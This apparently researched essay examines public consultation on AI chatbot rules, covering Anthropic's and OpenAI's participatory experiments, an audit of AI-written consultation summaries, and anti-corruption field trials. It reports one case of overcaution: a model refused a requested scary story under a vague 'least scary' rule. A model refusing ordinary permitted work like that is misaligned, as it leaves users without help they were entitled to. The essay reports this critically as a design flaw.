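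The finished document had 75 principles. About half its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. One of the statements that failed, "AI should be an ordained minister", had little support. The team had written two opposing seed statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The opinion groups disagreed about both, so neither became a rule.

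Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public's constitution had none, although one seed statement was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. Its closest principle was a general one about accepting people of different races, religions and backgrounds. A sample of Americans may not think much about how a chatbot sounds to people in other countries. In this case the company's staff gave more explicit protection to people outside the consultation than the participants did, so replacing staff with a public vote does not always help those who have no vote.

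To see what difference the public's rules made, the team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes, especially disability. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution.

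One example shows how a vague rule can go wrong. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution began telling one. The model with the public constitution declined, apparently because its rules included "Choose the response that is least scary". The people who supported that rule were probably thinking of chatbots that threaten users, not of ghost stories. They had voted on it without seeing what it would do, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

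A good rule can also have too little effect if the training prompts don't cover its subject. During training, a model compares pairs of replies to a set of prompts and learns which reply fits a principle better. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about people with disabilities, for example, can teach a model very little if none of the prompts involves disability.

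### What Anthropic has done since

The instructions told participants that the team would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". This was true of the experimental model, but the effect on the commercial product was much smaller. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a technical report on the models it announced in March 2024, mentions one additional principle from the public process, which encouraged Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of Claude's other principles were the same as in May 2023. One new principle is not many, even though about half the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, which left fewer than 75 new ones to consider.

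The January 2026 constitution, which replaced that list of principles, does not seem to have involved a public vote. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mentions only feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the new document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of its business customers, whose instructions rank above users'. This supports the argument that developer control currently matters more than local elites. The new format also makes the results of a vote like the one in 2023 harder to use. Staff could add a one-line rule to a list without changing anything else, but in a long essay they would have to fit the rule into the surrounding reasoning, where participants would have more trouble finding it.

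In March 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users, about 80 times as many people as took part in 2023, described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. On its web page, *Societal Impacts*, the team that does this research promises to use its findings in changes to Claude's behaviour. But the participants were customers who chose to respond, not a sample of the public, and they described their experiences instead of voting on rules. Such a study can reveal problems that a thousand Americans would miss, but it gives participants no particular say in what the company does about them.

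### OpenAI's survey of people in 19 countries

OpenAI instead showed people possible chatbot replies and tried to work out rules from the ones they preferred. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. About a third lived in the United States.

Participants had to read English, although they could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this biased the sample. In a country where few people read English, those who do are likely to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, so a survey can include 19 countries and still draw most of its respondents in several of them from the elite.

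Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Each prompt came with four replies. OpenAI had generated three to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the replies, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

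Asking people about actual replies avoids the problem of the scary story, since they can see what they are choosing. But they could not raise a subject that OpenAI had left out. If no prompt was about religious divorce, the survey could not reveal any flaws in how the Model Spec handled it.

OpenAI then compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, which they had not read. It gave an AI model the same prompts and replies and told it to rank the replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

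The ranker's 80 percent agreement with people is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like. OpenAI could test this by giving the ranker an altered version of the Model Spec. If agreement hardly fell, the original figure would be weak evidence that people support the document.

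An average can also hide a community that strongly disagrees. Suppose 950 people agree with the ranker 81.6 percent of the time, while 50 members of a minority faith agree only half the time. The average is still 80 percent. To detect this, researchers would have to calculate the rate separately for each community and survey enough members of each to make the results reliable.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, wrote changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI expects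 the researcher-led method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

The survey focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left their disagreements for later research. A view held by one small community was therefore unlikely to become a proposal, however strongly its members felt.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered the company's safety policies, changes it was already making to its products and whether a more permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. They were also less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

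There are good reasons not to adopt everything participants prefer. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a chatbot writing one persuasive political message may not want it to write a million, each aimed at a different voter. The survey's questions covered only single replies, so the answers could not show whether participants would accept persuasion on that scale.

Participants never checked the final proposals, and OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. If a rule differs from what people wanted, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company overruled them or misunderstood them. Sending the proposed wording to even 100 participants would have caught the worst misunderstandings, probably at a small fraction of the survey's cost.

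### How a summary can leave people out

Companies that collect thousands of comments will be tempted to have an AI model summarise them. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) proposes a way to check what such a summary omits and tests it on Canada's consultation about its national AI strategy.

The Canadian government received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. It used language models to classify the responses, had staff review the work at several stages, and drew on the results to write its report. Mahajan compared the report's six-sentence summaries of two topics with what people had written. He used 2,496 responses on education and skills and 2,757 on safety and public trust, after removing very short, duplicate and irrelevant ones.

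The method starts by using software to turn every response and every summary sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each participant then gets a coverage score:

Coverage = similarity between the participant's response and the closest summary sentence

A score near 1 means that at least one sentence in the summary is very close to what the person wrote. Mahajan counts people as excluded if they score more than one standard deviation below the average for their topic. To test whether a summary does better than chance, he picks six participants at random, treats their responses as the summary and recalculates everyone's score. He repeats this 2,000 times.

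By this measure, the official summaries did worse than random responses. Their average coverage was 0.514 on education, compared with 0.565 for the random responses, and 0.533 on trust, compared with 0.579. But the random responses may have scored better partly because of their style, since one member of the public is likely to write more like another than like a civil servant.

Mahajan reports that the summaries excluded 16.9 percent of participants on education and 15.3 percent on trust. These figures are very weak evidence about the quality of the summaries, because participants count as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, that will always be about 16 percent of people, however good the summary is.

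Mahajan grouped the responses by subject and found that exclusion was very uneven. On education, the exclusion rate was 78.6 percent among people who criticised how schools adopt technology and zero among those who wrote about skills for the digital economy. On trust, it was 88.1 percent among people who distrusted technology and its oversight and zero among those who wrote about building public trust in AI. Losing so many critics' comments can make respondents seem more supportive of technology than they are.

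The pattern has exceptions, though. Fewer than 1 percent of people in a group that the software labelled sceptical of AI in education were excluded, compared with half of those in a group that wanted transparency and regulation. The summaries seem to have missed only certain kinds of criticism.

Coverage also depended on how people wrote. After adjusting for several other features of the text, Mahajan estimates that coverage was about 0.04 lower for the shortest fifth of responses and about 0.02 higher for responses with assertive language. If this also happens in AI consultations, an organisation with a policy officer will be better represented than a cleaner who types two sentences on her phone, even when her point is better.

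A low score is a reason to read a response, but it does not prove that the summary left the response out. Mahajan gives the example of someone who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" includes the point in more general terms, but the two texts will be only moderately similar.

A summary can also cover a subject but misstate people's opinion of it. A sentence in one official summary said participants had emphasised critical thinking and ethics over narrow technical training. The people whose responses were closest to that sentence had wanted the humanities to replace AI-focused training, not supplement it. An embedding may treat two texts about the same subject as similar even when they disagree, so someone still has to read both.

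The study does not show that AI caused these omissions. Government staff reviewed the classifications, and Mahajan did not compare the report with one written without AI, which might have left out the same complaints. His audit also excluded 154 French-language responses across the two topics, so it cannot show how well the summaries represented people who responded in French.

Mahajan has released a free tool that lets an organiser revise a summary and see how the scores change. The most useful check is probably to have a person read the lowest-scoring responses and publish any important point that the summary missed. An organiser comparing two drafts should also keep the cut-off for exclusion fixed. If the software recalculates it from each draft's average, the excluded share may stay near 16 percent even when the second draft is much better.

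### Who could misuse each stage

Before a villager's complaint or a Catholic's vote becomes a rule, several people can change it or discard it. The table lists these gatekeepers and the records that would help an outsider detect this. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of these records, including Anthropic's data and code from before and after processing, and OpenAI's survey responses.

| Stage | Gatekeeper | Possible misuse | Record that would expose it |
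|---|---|---|---|
| Screening participants | Developer and survey company | Use a filter that removes likely critics | Screening questions, and the number and background of people who failed each one |
| Writing seed statements or prompts | Research staff | Leave out an awkward subject | Every draft, including those that staff rejected |
| Moderating | Partner organisation or staff | Delete unwelcome statements as "irrelevant" | Every deleted statement, with the reason and the moderator's role |
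| Scoring | Data analysts | Choose the groups or cut-off after seeing which rules would pass | A dated plan from before the vote, plus the anonymous votes and code |
| Merging and rewording | Research staff | Weaken a rule or combine it with a milder one | A table linking each original statement to the final wording |
| Summarising | Staff or an AI model | Drop minority views | The original comments, every draft of the summary and the lowest coverage scores |
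| Adopting | Internal reviewers | Reject whatever costs money | Every proposal, with the decision, the reason and who made it |
| Training | Engineers | Adopt a rule but include few examples of it | The number of relevant training prompts, and test results before and after |

The adoption record is probably the most important one for a company to improve. OpenAI points out that anyone can compare the published versions of its open-source Model Spec to see what changed. But readers can't tell from those versions which proposals reviewers rejected, or whether a change was made because the public asked for it or because the company had already planned it. A ledger that tracked promises to participants would help with both.

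Publishing everything would sometimes harm the people the records are meant to protect. A deleted statement may name someone, and votes from a very small group may not stay secret. The company could give the full records to an independent reviewer and publish a version without the identifying details. The reviewer should not be the organisation that moderated the statements, since it would be checking its own deletions.

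## Checking for capture and correcting it

Even if an organiser chooses a panel carefully and publishes how its votes became rules, leaders may still distort the result in a way nobody anticipated. Researchers have tested several methods of detecting this in development projects, where they could often measure something physical, such as a road or a sack of rice. An AI consultation needs something else to measure.

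### Auditing a village road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reports a trial in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically using about $8,800 of aid money. An elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by billing for more rock than they bought, or by persuading neighbours to work for nothing and charging the project for their wages.

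When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows away or sinks, so he also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals. On average, about 24 percent of spending was missing.

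In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction that government auditors were certain to inspect the project and read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4 percent. Guaranteed audits cut the share of road spending that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. Most versions of the analysis show a reduction of about eight percentage points, though one shows less than five. An audit cost about $335 per village and prevented about $468 of theft.

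Even with audits, almost a fifth of the money went missing, probably because the auditors could seldom prove theft. They found problems in 90 percent of villages, but mostly with paperwork, such as missing receipts. Audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to fear from a public reading of the findings.

Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, a large increase given that only 30 percent of all households had such work. Favouritism is a more likely explanation than relatives being reliable workers, because Olken found no similar increase for other people with many social connections.

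Villages reported prices accurately even without the threat of an audit. The missing money came from exaggerated quantities, which are harder to check. An AI company could similarly publish a community's rule word for word and then do little to train the model on it.

### What could take the place of the road

If a company publishes what participants said, what it adopted and why it rejected the rest, outsiders can check that record for gaps, as they could check a village's accounts. They need to test the model itself to learn whether its behaviour changed.

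Suppose the Catholic panel votes that a chatbot should mention Church teaching on divorce only when someone asks. A tester could write 200 conversations about divorce where nobody asks. If the model mentions the teaching in 120 of them before the change and in 10 afterwards, it now follows the rule much more often. The tester should also include conversations where someone does ask, because otherwise a model that never mentions the teaching would get a perfect score.

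Two details of Olken's method would be worth copying. He did not tell villagers about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived. A tester should likewise keep the test conversations secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass without improving its other replies. Olken also used test roads as a baseline. Models sometimes break even rules that a company sincerely wants them to follow, so the tester could get a similar baseline by measuring how often the model breaks a comparable rule that the company has every reason to enforce. If the model breaks that rule 5 percent of the time and the panel's rule 40 percent of the time, the company should have to explain the difference.

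A test cannot show why a company adopted a rule or whose idea it was, so it does not replace the published record. A good result for one version of the model may not hold for the next. The company should not choose the same friendly tester every year. Olken warns that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they dealt with repeatedly, and suggests rotating them.

### Why the route of a comment form mattered

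Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. The team building the road had to explain its spending at three public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head usually issued the invitations. Olken's staff arranged for 300 or 500 extra invitations in some villages. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, and almost all the additional people were from outside the elite.

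The invitations hardly changed the total amount of missing money. They reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but made no difference to missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. Olken attributes this to workers coming to defend their own pay, whereas everyone could leave it to someone else to check the gravel. Lack of information does not seem to be the reason, since villagers' suspicions were more accurate about materials than about wages.

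In other villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers put their forms in a sealed box, and a member of the research project read a summary at the meeting. They returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. Olken randomly assigned villages to receive the forms either through schoolchildren, who took them home, or through neighbourhood heads, who were affiliated with the village government.

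Where the forms went through schools, missing spending on the roads fell by 5 to 9 points, although in some versions of the analysis this could have been due to chance. Where they went through neighbourhood heads, it did not fall at all. Yet the forms from these villages, where more money was missing, were more favourable, with an average rating of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the forms sent through schools. This is probably because neighbourhood heads gave the forms to people who already approved of the project. Choosing respondents this way would have skewed the results without anyone altering an answer, and the sealed box could not prevent it.

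The complaints seem to have helped mainly by showing people that others agreed with them. Villages with forms were no more likely to discuss corruption at a meeting than villages with invitations alone, but they were slightly more likely to take serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier, though this remained rare.

An AI developer should keep leaders away from every stage of a complaints channel, including the invitation to use it. A link shown to every user in the chatbot would be safer than one in a newsletter that a religious council edits. Someone independent should summarise the complaints, because the company has its own reasons to soften them. People must also be able to complain without their chatbot account, which may reveal who they are. If a council insists on helping, the developer could copy Olken's experiment by sending half the forms through the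 council and half directly to randomly chosen members. If the forms sent through the council come back clearly more favourable, the council may be choosing who gets them.

As with wages and gravel, people are more likely to report a problem that harms them personally than one that affects their whole community. A widow who receives a cruel reply about her husband's death has a strong reason to complain. Few people will spend an evening checking whether the chatbot treats their faith fairly across hundreds of topics, so the developer should pay someone to do that.

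### Telling members what they should receive

People may not complain because they do not know what they were promised. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in Indonesia's subsidised rice programme. Formal leaders' families had also received more than their share of this programme. Poor households were entitled to buy 15 kilograms a month at about a fifth of the market price, but local officials sold them less and charged them more, so they received only about a third of the intended subsidy. Only 30 percent of these households knew they were on the official list.

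The researchers worked with the government in 572 villages. In 378 of them, chosen at random, the government mailed eligible households a card stating how much rice they could buy. These households received 26 percent more subsidy, and the amount of rice lost before reaching any household fell by between 33 and 58 percent, with a wide margin of error. A smaller but clear gain remained 18 months later.

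Poor households that were not on the official list received no less rice in villages with cards. The Indonesian government had worried that village heads were bending the rules to help these households, in which case stricter enforcement could have hurt them. The finding means that such help does not explain most of the missing rice.

Some cards also gave the official price, and these raised the subsidy by about twice as much as cards without it, though this comparison is less certain. In some villages, staff put up posters listing the eligible households and played an announcement over the mosque's loudspeaker. This doubled the gain compared with mailing the cards alone. Banerjee and colleagues think public information made it easier for people to demand their rice together, because each household knew its neighbours had heard the same thing. They also found more protests in villages with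 cards.

Even this programme depended on gatekeepers. Rural post offices often relied on village leaders to say who lived where, and only 15 percent of the households that got a card received it directly from a postal worker. In several villages, staff found the cards still in a drawer in the village head's office. Cards were more likely to arrive in places that people considered less corrupt, so the villages that most needed them were the least likely to get them. Eligible households in villages with cards still received only about 41 percent of the subsidy they were due, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

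An AI developer could send community members a short notice after a consultation. A useful notice would name the people who spoke, summarise what they recommended and give the exact wording of any new rule. It would also show how the chatbot should now answer a typical question, so that anyone who gets a different answer has specific grounds for complaint. A notice that said only "We consulted your community" would be like a rice card that left out the amount and the price. The developer should publish the notice as well as sending it privately, so that members know others have seen it. It may still produce fewer complaints than the rice cards did, because a badly worded rule rarely leaves anyone short of food.

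### Paying leaders in stages

An outside agency can also give leaders a reason to behave well before anyone complains. Platteau and Gaspart (2003), in *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development*, analyse aid paid in instalments. The agency pays part of the aid, checks how it was used, and pays the rest only if the leader has treated the members properly.

Paying in instalments may fail in theory, because a purely selfish leader has no reason to behave once the last payment arrives. The agency can foresee this and may withhold that payment, which gives the leader less reason to behave beforehand. Platteau argues that a local norm can prevent this. If villagers will not let a leader reduce their share between payments, a leader who plans to steal more later has to take the larger amount from the start and risk discovery.

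In an invented example, a leader can take 10 percent of a $10,000 grant, or $1,000, without anyone objecting. If he instead takes half of each payment, the agency may catch him after the first and cancel the second. The table shows how much he can expect to make by taking half.

| First payment | Second payment | Chance of getting caught | Expected gain from taking half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% | $3,750 |
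| $5,000 | $5,000 | 90% | $2,750 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 50% | $2,750 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 90% | $950 |

He is better off taking 10 percent only in the last case, so the agency has to both hold back most of the money and be very good at catching fraud.

Platteau doubts that many agencies can manage this. Those that want quick results pay too much at the start, and an agency that competes for local partners may lose them to one that sets fewer conditions. A leader who gets caught can move on to another donor unless agencies warn each other. Agencies have little reason to do so, because the public often withdraws support from charities that admit to fraud. He suggests that funders should treat a reported fraud as a sign of good monitoring.

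Capture is also hard to detect because the people who know most about it may keep quiet. A villager may depend on the same patron for life, long after an aid agency has left at the end of its few years there. Penalties can even strengthen a leader's support. The members of the Sahelian association who re-elected their dishonest founder thought the donor had unfairly humiliated him by taking away his jeep and scooters.

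In an AI consultation, the benefit granted in stages would usually be recognition. A developer could appoint an organisation as an adviser for six months and renew the appointment only if a random sample of members agreed that it had reported their views fairly. If the organisation failed this test, the developer should keep consulting its members another way. Ending the consultation would punish members for their leaders' conduct and might lead them to defend those leaders.

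A community can use the same method on the developer. If a company wants to thank an association by name in an announcement, the association could withhold its endorsement until an independent tester has confirmed that the new rule works. This would work less well if the company could easily find a less demanding association, just as aid agencies have less influence when recipients can easily find a less demanding donor.

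### Keeping chiefs out of project management

A more drastic safeguard is to take a project out of leaders' hands. In *Chief for a Day*, Voors, Turley and colleagues tested this in 56 villages around a rainforest park in Sierra Leone. Each village received a grant averaging $437 and chose a project at a public meeting, usually a construction project such as a latrine, a guesthouse or a mosque. The researchers then randomly decided who would manage it. In some villages, the chief, the women's leader and the youth leader took charge. In the others, the researchers drew names from a bag to form a committee of three heads of household.

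Engineers later visited every village without knowing who had managed the project. They estimated the value of what had been built or supplied and looked for materials that someone had used privately. Voors and colleagues found little evidence that leaders had taken project resources, and concluded that leaders managed the projects better than the committees did. The chiefs and villagers they compared had similar levels of education, so schooling probably does not explain the difference in performance. That difference was related to the chief's power. Powerful chiefs may be better at getting people to work, or they may obstruct a committee that has taken their place.

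Duchoslav's (2013) master's thesis on the same trial, *Limiting Elite Capture in Community Driven Development*, reached a less favourable conclusion about chiefs. Duchoslav looked at how much of each grant the managers requested in cash, officially to pay for labour. Fieldworkers believed this money usually went to the chief as a kind of tax. Villages with committees requested less cash, which Duchoslav took as a sign of less capture, but their projects were no more successful.

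Voors and colleagues call the cash measure "more ambiguous", because chiefs may honestly have expected to hire more skilled workers. Their comparison of the grant with the finished building is more direct, which makes their conclusion more convincing. But with only 56 villages, the researchers could have missed a modest amount of theft. The three leaders may also have monitored one another, a check that a chief acting alone would not face. Drawing names from a bag prevented the committees from picking the most capable villagers.

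The result is a reason not to exclude leaders from every part of an AI consultation. A mosque's committee may be much better than three randomly chosen worshippers at finding a hall, arranging interpreters and reminding people to come. Anyone can see whether the hall was booked, so these tasks are fairly safe to hand over. Choosing whom to invite and writing the summary are harder to check, and the developer should give them to someone else.

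### Monitoring clinics in Uganda

In a trial in Uganda, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson brought residents and health workers together to discuss the local clinic and agree on a plan to improve it. Banerjee and colleagues describe large effects on health, and note that the programme combined information with a chance to organise. The trial became a prominent example of what community monitoring could achieve, but a later, larger study did not replicate the result.

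The larger trial is a better guide to what would happen if a government ran such meetings everywhere, because a small study can find a large effect partly by luck. The first trial may still have been right, since clinics and their problems change over time. Voors and colleagues describe the wider evidence on community monitoring as disappointing or mixed.

An AI company could hold similar meetings between its staff and members of a community that end with a written list of changes. If the first one goes well, the company should repeat it with several other communities and different staff before it relies on the method. It should also judge each meeting by testing the model afterwards, because people may enjoy a discussion that changes nothing.

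### A proposed ledger of participation

These checks all depend on records that link what people said to what the company did. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a format for these records, the Participation Ledger, which software can read and auditors can check. Each entry connects a person's contribution to a change in the system and to tests from before and after the change. In the diocese, an entry might link a divorced man's comment to the rule about Church teaching, and then to the 200 test conversations. Anyone with access could run the same conversations on the next version of the model and see whether the company had kept its promise.

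The ledger would also record how the organiser found participants, what they consented to and what they were paid, and it would label intermediaries as such. This would have shown whether Allegheny County's meetings about its child-welfare tool included any families or only service providers.

Two other parts of the proposal would benefit participants. "Capability Vouchers" would let a community's authorised representatives restrict or pause part of a system, within limits the organisation using the ledger had accepted in advance. "Participation Credits" would pay people for as long as the tests they contributed remained useful, for instance by catching a fault in a later version.

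So far the ledger is a design. It draws on documents from four urban planning projects, which included a workshop with 29 participants and a collection of more than 16,000 images of public spaces. These documents mostly described participation in ordinary prose and seldom linked specific contributions to specific changes. The proposal includes a check that records fit the format and a plan to evaluate the ledger in real projects, but no evaluation results.

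It has not yet shown that a company would keep such records honestly, that outsiders would read them, or that participants would gain influence as a result. The vouchers also bring back the gatekeeping problem, as any power to veto a product does. The format can record who holds a voucher, but the community still needs a way to remove that person.

### When leaders and members disagree

Platteau recommends looking for fraud indirectly, by comparing what poor people received with what the project should have given them. A developer can similarly ask leaders and members the same question in private and compare their answers.

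Suppose a developer consults 15 community leaders, and 12 of them (80 percent) want the model to refuse to discuss a certain topic. The developer also asks 400 randomly chosen members, and 40 percent want the same, so support among all members is probably between 35 and 45 percent.

Fifteen people is a small group, so the developer should check whether chance could explain the gap. If 15 members were drawn at random and each had a 40 percent chance of wanting a refusal, the probability that exactly 12 would want one is:

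455 × 0.4^12 × 0.6^3 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

There are 455 ways to pick 12 people out of 15. Adding the much smaller probabilities for 13, 14 and 15 brings the total probability to about 0.2 percent. Even if the true figure among members were 45 percent, the probability would be only about 0.6 percent, so the leaders almost certainly differ from the members on this question.

The test is much weaker for smaller gaps. If 9 of the 15 leaders had wanted a refusal, their support would still have been 20 points higher than the members'. But a random draw would produce 9 or more about 9.5 percent of the time, so the developer could not be confident that the two groups differed. A developer that compares 40 questions with a cut-off of 5 percent should also expect up to two false alarms, even if leaders and members agree on everything.

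A real difference between leaders and members does not by itself show capture, because leaders may have good reasons to disagree. Suppose leaders want an AI to refuse questions about whether a sick person should fast. They may have visited worshippers in hospital and seen people harmed by bad advice, and they gain nothing from the refusal. If they want it to refuse questions about how to report misconduct by clergy, the refusal would protect the leaders themselves, even though the difference between leaders' and members' answers could be the same.

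To make a case for capture, the developer would need to find out whether the leaders influenced the final rule and whether they or their organisations gained from it. It would help to know whether they presented their own opinion as the members'. If the developer had already followed the members, the leaders' view would have had no effect. The developer should also check who chose the 15 leaders, since a gatekeeper may have left out leaders who disagreed.

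Agreement would not rule out capture either. Members may repeat what a leader has told them, or may not trust a promise of privacy. A survey of 400 people will include only about 20 from a subgroup that makes up 5 percent of the community, too few to learn much about what that subgroup wants.

When the developer finds a gap between leaders' and members' views, it can ask the leaders to write down their reasons, show these to a new random sample of members alongside the best opposing arguments, and ask the question again in private. If support for refusing the fasting topic rises from 40 to 70 percent, the leaders probably knew something that members had not considered. If support stays near 40 percent, the developer may still decide that the leaders are right, but it should publish both figures and take responsibility for the rule instead of attributing it to the community.
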